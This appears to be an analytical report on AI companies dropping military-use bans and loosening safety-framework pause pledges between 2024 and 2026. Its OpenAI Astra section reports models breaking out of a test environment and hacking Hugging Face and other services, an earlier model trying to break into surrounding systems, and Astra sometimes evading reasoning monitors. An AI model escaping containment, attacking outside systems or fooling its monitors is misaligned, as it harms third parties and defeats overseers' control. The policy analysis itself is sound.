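Other leading AI companies were also seeking defense work by November 2024, and some were revising their own policies or making exceptions to them (Hays, 2024, *The new 'land grab' for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*). The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had previously banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

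That description fits Meta. Its Llama usage policy barred "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage." On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for US government agencies, defense contractors and the governments of the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It has since worked with Anduril on headsets for soldiers, for which Anduril won a $159 million Army prototyping contract. Meta kept the general ban and said who was exempt, so the change was easier for outsiders to see than OpenAI's deletion. The description also fits Google, which dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

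The description of a company dropping a ban on military use fits Anthropic poorly. The index's timeline for Anthropic starts in November 2024, with a partnership to bring Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies, and lists no earlier ban. Anthropic has probably relaxed some rules for government customers, which is different from dropping a ban on military work. In 2025 it built models that refuse less often when handling classified material, and it has written exceptions into its usage policy.

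Three large companies, not counting Anthropic, loosened their rules within about 13 months. Observers had never thought all three equally sincere, so growing military demand and competition probably explain the timing better than the character of any one company does. OpenAI's decision to take military work therefore reveals less about its motives than it would have if the other two had kept their bans. Its unannounced edit reveals more, because Meta faced similar pressure and left its old rule published.

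## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance

Google made its pledge in 2018, while thousands of its employees were protesting against a military contract. It withdrew the pledge in February 2025, about a year after OpenAI deleted its ban on military use. When a company makes a promise under pressure from its staff, the promise may reflect what the staff cared about much more than what its leaders did.

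### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. The deal was part of an effort by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to break into government work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google worked through the contractor ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) reported that it did so to conceal its role.

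After the news broke, more than 4,600 employees signed a petition and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the petition asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy renouncing such work. On June 1, 2018, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to head off a rebellion.

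Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Most of them described aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, but the post from Google also listed four kinds of "AI applications we will not pursue":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed it)
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them
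- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. He also said Google was willing to adapt its approach as it learned and would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

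Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, had reason to call the pledge vague, because it didn't clearly rule out even Project Maven. The project's software picked out objects in drone footage, which can help an air force choose targets. But Google's executives had defended the work as non-offensive, and on that description its principal purpose was not to injure anyone.

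### What Google gave up

Executives had played down Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was more than $100 billion.

Later in 2018 Google decided not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it wasn't bidding because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and because it lacked the government certifications that parts of the contract required. In a longer version of the statement, in Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, the company added that it would have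 bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to use several vendors.

So Google probably had little chance of winning JEDI, whatever its principles. If that chance was 5%, the company gave up about $50 million a year in expected revenue, not $1 billion.

The pledge calmed a revolt among employees Google would have struggled to replace, so an opportunistic company would probably have made it too. Suppose the probability of making the pledge was 75% for an opportunistic company and 90% for a sincere one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and an observer who was 25% confident in Google's sincerity should have become about 29% confident. Google's earlier decision to take on Maven through an intermediary was probably stronger evidence against its sincerity than the pledge was for it.

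Leaving Maven did hurt Google later. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the contract in 2018. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, quotes the report in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, his account of trying to stop a later deal (Turner, 2026). But Google's leaders may not have foreseen this reluctance in 2018, so it is weak evidence about their motives.

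### DeepMind's condition

DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, had obtained a stronger promise. TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders got Google to agree that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. This is better evidence that DeepMind's founders were sincere than the 2018 pledge is that Google was. The founders asked for the condition when they could still have refused to sell, and they weren't under pressure from a staff revolt. It is unclear how much they gave up for it, since nobody has shown that they accepted a lower price.

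The promise weakened as DeepMind lost its independence. The lab's leaders had hoped that an outside ethics board would govern the use of their technology, but the board met only once. Google soon replaced it with the AI principles, which narrowed a ban on all military use to a ban on weapons, allowing other sales to militaries. No one announced a reversal. DeepMind tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other AI team, Google Brain. By 2024 Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to customers that included Israel's Ministry of Defense, under a wider contract called Project Nimbus.

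In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking its leaders to cut off military users. Google replied that Nimbus was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But several employees told TIME that the company could see little of what governments did with its cloud services, so it may have been unable to tell whether customers were following its rules.

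At a staff meeting that June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said the lab would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance. By August, Google had met none of the letter's demands. About eight months after Ibrahim's assurance, Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

### The 2025 revision

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new principles on February 4, 2025, in Google's *Responsible AI*. They presented three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention that Google had removed its list of applications it would not pursue.

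Google kept parts of the list but reworded them. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google's work would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and that the company would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Google dropped only the specific promises about weapons and surveillance without replacing them.

They gave several reasons for revising the principles. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. Countries were also competing to lead in AI. The two men believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security."

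Two months later, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition to get the chance to build human-level AI. Hassabis said he had not. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could assume democratic values would win, and that anyone could now use capable open models for anything. But he said "nothing's changed about our principles," because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

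Turner objects that a principle is meant to bind people beforehand, so that they can't argue their way around it later. A company that decides case by case whether the benefits are large enough has not committed itself to anything in particular. The text of the 2018 post supports him, because it introduced the list containing the weapons ban as an addition to Google's general objectives. The ban was therefore more than one application of a cost-benefit test. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google in 2023, also criticized the company for reversing its position on military AI.

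### The geopolitical argument

Some of what Hassabis described was new. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and AI had become far more useful to armies. Competition with China was less new. The Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, so Google could already have defended Project Maven in 2018 by arguing that democracies needed to stay ahead. Still, someone who sincerely opposed building weapons in 2018 could have changed their mind after watching the war in Ukraine.

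That would justify loosening the weapons ban, but not necessarily deleting it. Google could have made an exception for air defense, for example. Turner later drafted contract terms for Google that did roughly this, allowing missile defense but ruling out autonomous targeting without human control. Hassabis told Perrigo that Google had a moral duty to take on some specialized work, and gave cyber defense and biosecurity as examples. But the old principles explicitly allowed cybersecurity work for the military, and nothing in them prohibited biosecurity work.

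The geopolitical argument is much weaker for surveillance. Google had ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, which arguably left it free to help a democracy track a hostile army. It is hard to see why democracies would need help with surveillance that violates those norms, particularly from a company that wants AI development to follow "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights." Google could answer that its remaining promise on human rights already covers abusive surveillance, but in 2018 it listed the two separately, presumably because it thought the surveillance line added something. Neither the announcement nor Hassabis's answer to Perrigo gave a specific reason for removing that line.

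Hassabis's point about open models applies to both weapons and surveillance. If a government can download a good model, Google prevents less harm by refusing to supply one. But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that democracies need Google's help. If good models are available to everyone, democracies can get them elsewhere. And Google's refusal to allow its models to be used for weapons still matters if they are good enough to affect national security.

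On February 14, ten days after the revision, Axios (2025) published an interview in which Hassabis warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He can regret the race and believe that Google has to compete in it without contradicting himself. But a company that treats competition as reason enough to drop a restraint could drop almost any restraint, because it will nearly always have competitors.

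### Classified work and the drone contest

On April 27, 2026, Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow the military to use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The terms permit "any lawful government purpose" but state that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that legal experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

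Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He thought OpenAI's contract offered a firmer guarantee on surveillance, although OpenAI had published too little of it for him to be certain.

Google had been more restrained two months earlier. According to The Next Web, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms in February, after an internal ethics review. This became public only when Bloomberg revealed it the day after the classified deal. Google hadn't sought credit for withdrawing, so it probably wasn't trying to improve its public reputation, though it may have wanted to avoid another staff protest like the one over Maven. Still, the withdrawal is probably better evidence than the 2018 pledge that someone at Google cared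 about the restraint, because no petition had forced it.

Google seems to distinguish between building a weapon and supplying a general-purpose model to people who might use it in one. Turner accepts that the review constrained Google in the drone case. But he objects that Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of uses it never learns about, and the Pentagon doesn't have to tell it how the model is used on a classified network.

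### Employees' bargaining power

By the time Google made the deal, more than 580 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work, and about a thousand eventually signed. Turner had spent two months trying to stop the deal from within the company. About 250 colleagues joined his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had personally pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. Hassabis referred him to senior policy staff, who never told him what they thought of it. Turner says senior managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign the deal.

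In May, DeepMind's UK workers began a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* (Outlook Business) reported that their demands included restoring the 2018 commitment. But Google kept its Pentagon contract, and several people left over its military work. In June, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) covered the departure of René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. In October, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who also left, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

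Employees had lost much of the leverage they had in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened them, and that after the Maven protests Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier for Google, because its competitors had accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them.

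The timing of the 2025 revision fits this explanation. Google had ignored the DeepMind letter the year before, so its leaders had reason to expect that they could drop the pledge without another revolt. Their beliefs about geopolitics may have changed too, but the company had been willing to do military work before the protests. If its leaders never shared the protesters' objections, the revision mainly shows that observers who thought the pledge reflected the leaders' convictions were wrong, and it gives little evidence of how the leaders' motives changed.

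Hassabis is a different case because he had made personal commitments. He helped negotiate the 2014 condition and, like Dean, signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, then co-wrote the announcement that dropped Google's ban. We can therefore learn more about him from his reversal than about Google from its own. He may sincerely have changed his mind, or he may have given way as the lab came to depend on Google's computing power. His defenders can say that he does more good by staying and arguing from within. Turner replies that this influence produced no binding limit in the classified contract, though outsiders can't know whether Hassabis prevented something worse.

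Dean left Google in the summer of 2026. Turner thought this honored the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal.

The employees who resigned in protest sent the clearest costly signals. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay. Google can't reverse such a sacrifice, but each resignation also leaves it with fewer employees likely to resist the next contract.

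## Competitor clauses in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Google cited competition when it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, although the pledge contained no exception for that. Some companies' safety frameworks now include such an exception, a competitor clause that applies when a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards. A company that uses the clause isn't breaking its promise, so observers have to judge how much the promise was worth after the company added the clause.

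### OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous capability. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. Safety work on the model could continue at any rating. In one of the framework's examples, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model would reach critical in cybersecurity within six months, when it finished training. OpenAI would then stop training it until the safeguards were in place. None of these commitments depended on what other companies did.

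OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it still promised to "halt further development" of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. But it added a section about rivals. If another developer released a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" this, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It set three conditions:

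- OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause affects OpenAI's promise to halt training only indirectly. The halt lasts until OpenAI has safeguards that meet its standard for critical models, so a lower standard could end it sooner. OpenAI did not write that it may keep training because a rival does.

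The second condition is the most useful to outsiders, particularly since OpenAI had deleted its military ban without an announcement. The first depends on OpenAI's own judgment, and outsiders can check the third only as far as OpenAI shares the information. OpenAI can also take rivals into account in a less visible way, to which it attached none of the three conditions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and how well those companies protect them.

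The revision also changed which capabilities OpenAI tracks:

| Tracked in 2023 | Status from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Chemical and biological still tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to a research list |
| Persuasion | Dropped from the framework; OpenAI relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse |
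| Model autonomy | Self-improvement still tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to a research list |

OpenAI gave a reason for each change. It said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that its analysis of the autonomy risks was not yet mature enough. These are reasonable grounds for studying the risks further, but OpenAI's promise to halt development covers only tracked categories. In 2023, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, because that ability counted as critical. From 2025, that ability alone no longer required a halt.

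OpenAI's thresholds moved in both directions. In 2023 its example of a critical ability in AI research was finding and validating, without human help, a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 threshold looks much harder to reach, because it requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But OpenAI lowered the cybersecurity threshold. A critical model originally had to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, while from 2025 it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems." This change made it easier to trigger a halt, so avoiding one cannot have been OpenAI's only aim.

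In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. The newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better, partly because it dealt with misaligned models inside the company. But the post argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, since OpenAI didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

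The timing of OpenAI's competitor clause is ambiguous evidence of its motives. OpenAI added the clause before its safeguard requirements had delayed a model, which looks better than adding it to justify releasing a delayed one. But it also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of creating meaningful risks of severe harm, and by June 2025 they were approaching the high threshold for biology. The company could see that the framework would soon become burdensome.

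### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's promise was looser from the start. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defined "critical capability levels" at which a model might pose heightened risk without safeguards. If a model came close to one before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. So it could keep training if it could otherwise ensure that the model didn't reach the level without safeguards. The company called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025.

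The company has revised the framework three times since then. The version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists the first revision on February 4, 2025, the day Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April 17, 2026. Its rules for accepting risk take rivals into account in two places.

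The first concerns releasing a model that people could misuse to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind considers how capable other public models are and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. The company doesn't require these release safeguards for internal use or further development.

Further development does depend on security against theft of the model, and should stop if that security is inadequate. But Google DeepMind can accept its security as adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to comparable models, so a rival's weak security can help Google DeepMind's own count as adequate.

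OpenAI has to announce when it makes an exception because of a rival's recklessness. Google DeepMind can consider that recklessness in an ordinary risk assessment, and its rules for accepting risk don't require it to announce that it relied on this factor or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders might therefore never learn that a competitor's behavior had changed a decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, found the new version better overall but still heavily dependent on internal judgment. It also noted that this was the only version the company had published without a press release.

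*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The evidence that Meta weakened a promise to stop comes from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, in a finding that also covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### The index's finding on pause pledges

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a company survey. The institute gathered evidence until June 3, 2026, and averaged the experts' grades. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds, and that some had cited conditions related to competitors. The experts thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

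Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* gives some reasons for caution: the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, several of the reviewers share its concerns, and only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The low response rate hardly affects the finding on pauses, because all four companies named in that finding responded.

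A bigger problem is that "weakened or voided" covers very different changes. OpenAI still promised to halt development of a critical model, though it had narrowed the promise and added a way to lower the standard. Google DeepMind had never promised a halt without an alternative. The index recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their retreat on pause commitments, but its main recommendations for OpenAI and Meta didn't mention pauses.

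The index's summary doesn't specify which promise Meta changed or how. It credits the company with a more detailed framework and ranks it fourth, up from sixth. Meta may well have weakened its promise, but readers can't tell from the summary whether the change resembled OpenAI's clause, Google DeepMind's broader discretion, or neither.

The frameworks are also vague in ways that have little to do with competitors. Researchers scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that combined the best practices already in use across the twelve would have scored 54%. The researchers found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or determine whether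 it had kept its word. A company may not need a competitor clause to get out of such a commitment.

### Conditional promises

The case for a competitor clause resembles Hassabis's point about open models. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by keeping strict filters on its own, and it may lose customers to the less careful company. Anthropic made a similar argument when it revised its own commitment in February 2026, writing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

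A conditional promise can also be more honest than an unconditional one. Few people expected any of these companies to stop for years while its competitors carried on. Leaders who make an unconditional promise they don't expect to keep mislead the employees and officials who rely on it. If the promise has clear conditions, those people at least know in advance when it will stop applying.

Every company can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards. Three companies might protect similar models at level 10 on some scale of safeguards while a fourth releases one at level 3. If matching a rival is enough, as it can be for Google DeepMind's security, all three could drop to 3. OpenAI's conditions are better designed, because a company that had to stay more protective than the fourth would stop slightly above 3 and could go lower only if another company did so first. Even so, the least careful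 company would set the standard for everyone. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades in the index, so one of them could be that company if its models are capable enough.

The argument about harm is also much stronger for misuse than for accidents. A rival's unprotected model gives a terrorist an alternative, but it doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape from a test environment. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company doesn't list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for release, although it still compares security. OpenAI's clause covers every tracked category, including self-improvement. The clause's first condition should usually rule out using it for self-improvement, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

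Promises that depend on competitors are also unlikely to produce a pause when one is needed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None committed to pausing first. A company could reasonably take this position because it thinks pausing alone is pointless, but a company that doesn't want to pause at all could take it too.

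The existence of a competitor clause reveals little about a company's motives, but its conditions reveal more. An opportunistic company would rather not have to announce that it is lowering its safeguards, or prove that it is still more careful than the rival it blames. OpenAI's conditions would deter such a company more than Google DeepMind's would. But OpenAI could have left its 2023 promise unchanged, and adding any exception made it easier for competitors to justify theirs.

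### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. A few weeks later, OpenAI had to apply its rules for critical models for the first time, to a different model called Astra.

On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical rating for Astra. It paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement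 learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI halted a large training run on preliminary evidence, before it had confirmed a critical rating for Astra, which was more cautious than waiting for a final answer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on August 28 and confirmed the rating on September 1. Two days later it released Astra with a critical rating (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first announcement.

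It is less clear that OpenAI did everything its framework required. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued under the new controls, although the 2025 framework called for a halt to "further development." OpenAI could reply that the halt was meant to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it had done so for the work that continued. But the framework gave examples of safeguards only for models with high capabilities. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached critical, yet on August 18 it was still describing a revision as future work. It was therefore setting the standard for Astra while deciding whether Astra could meet it.

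OpenAI chose substantial safeguards. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when OpenAI removed its usual protections, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI also relied on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to. OpenAI itself again decided whether the remaining risk was low enough for release.

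OpenAI may also have missed an earlier occasion to stop. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (Fortune, 2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that a model OpenAI had been using internally appeared to meet the critical criteria. OpenAI says it rated its models before Astra as high rather than critical. Calvin's claim was hard to check because OpenAI still hadn't published a full technical account of the hack when it announced the new safeguards.

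An opportunistic company would also have done some of this. OpenAI had to secure its systems after its models hacked five outside services, whatever its leaders thought about safety, and officials were watching. EU law has also required leading developers to adopt a safety framework since August 2025, which makes openly ignoring one riskier. The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. The longer hold on the largest run is better evidence, because OpenAI had already resumed smaller-scale work and had commercial reasons to resume the rest.

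OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but didn't put a figure on the delays. Forlini cites an estimate of $4 million to $15 million, which covers only the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, for as long as OpenAI keeps it in place. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, doubted that short pauses would mean much if OpenAI could train most of Astra's successor within about a week. A company gives up less by pausing if it can make up the lost time that quickly.

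On balance, OpenAI kept the central part of its promise. It slowed its most important training because of a warning, without first rewriting the framework. However, it interpreted the promise generously and judged its own compliance. OpenAI didn't mention the competitor clause in its August and September posts about Astra, and it would have had trouble invoking the clause against Anthropic, its closest competitor. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June with safeguards against misuse, so OpenAI could not easily have claimed that Anthropic lacked comparable ones.

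## Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, about six months before OpenAI slowed its training of Astra. Anthropic published a long explanation and a log of the changes, whereas OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use without an announcement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework, also defended it in public and answered critics. Outsiders therefore know much more about Anthropic's reasoning than about OpenAI's or Google's.

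### The 2023 policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It consisted of what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments, and it grouped the required safeguards into sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set. ASL-3 was stricter and dealt mainly with the risk that people with modest resources and expertise might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, and planned to define them once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

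Anthropic put its promise to pause in bold on the second page. As quoted by Mowshowitz, it wrote that by following this scheme it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if it could build them before it could comply with the matching safety procedures. In another early statement, included in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic described the pause as temporary.

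Anthropic also reserved the right to revise the policy, and wrote in a footnote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency." *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, quotes Anthropic's example of such an emergency, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. This exception would not have covered a competitor that merely had weaker filters.

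METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had suggested a much broader exception. It developed the general idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. METR worried that cautious companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it proposed that a company could allow itself to continue in that case. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to accept responsibility for going ahead.

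### Wider exceptions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic adopted something close to METR's suggestion in version 2.0 of its policy, on October 15, 2024, six months before OpenAI added its competitor clause. Under the new clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

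The 2023 exception required an imminent catastrophe, but ordinary competition could produce the situation described in 2024. Williams and Freund conclude that from then on all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic didn't present them that way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

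Several smaller changes also loosened the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its public page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a required safety margin. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had made its teams test often instead of testing well. The lapses were minor, and Anthropic disclosed them when it could have kept quiet, but it responded to each missed requirement by relaxing it.

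In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The promise was meant to ensure that when Anthropic reached one level, it would already know where it would have to stop next. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't come neatly grouped into levels, and it added some new thresholds in the same update.

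On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of its models. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. Anthropic said the main danger at this level was that many people would get unfiltered help with weapons. It said they were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak, a way around a model's filters, than through theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

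This argument is reasonable, though a thief could publish a stolen model and give everyone unfiltered access at once. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a model and had to start complying. The argument didn't depend on recent events, so Anthropic could have made it when it rewrote the policy seven months earlier. Mowshowitz complains that the company changed requirements when they became inconvenient, and this is probably the clearest example.

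### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the same week as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It divided the policy's safeguards into two groups. Anthropic said it would carry out the first group whatever its competitors did. The second group contained measures it thought the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

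| Subject | Before February 24, 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training or delays release, unless it uses the competitor clause | Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations |
| Models that help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or stronger ones, whatever competitors do |
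| Protection against theft by state-backed attackers | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must show in writing that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate requirement; the main threshold for AI research is higher |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher ASLs, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, nonbinding goals |
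| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some unreleased models |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed the main procedures. The change concerned what Anthropic would do about more dangerous future models and, as Williams and Freund point out, did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

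Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

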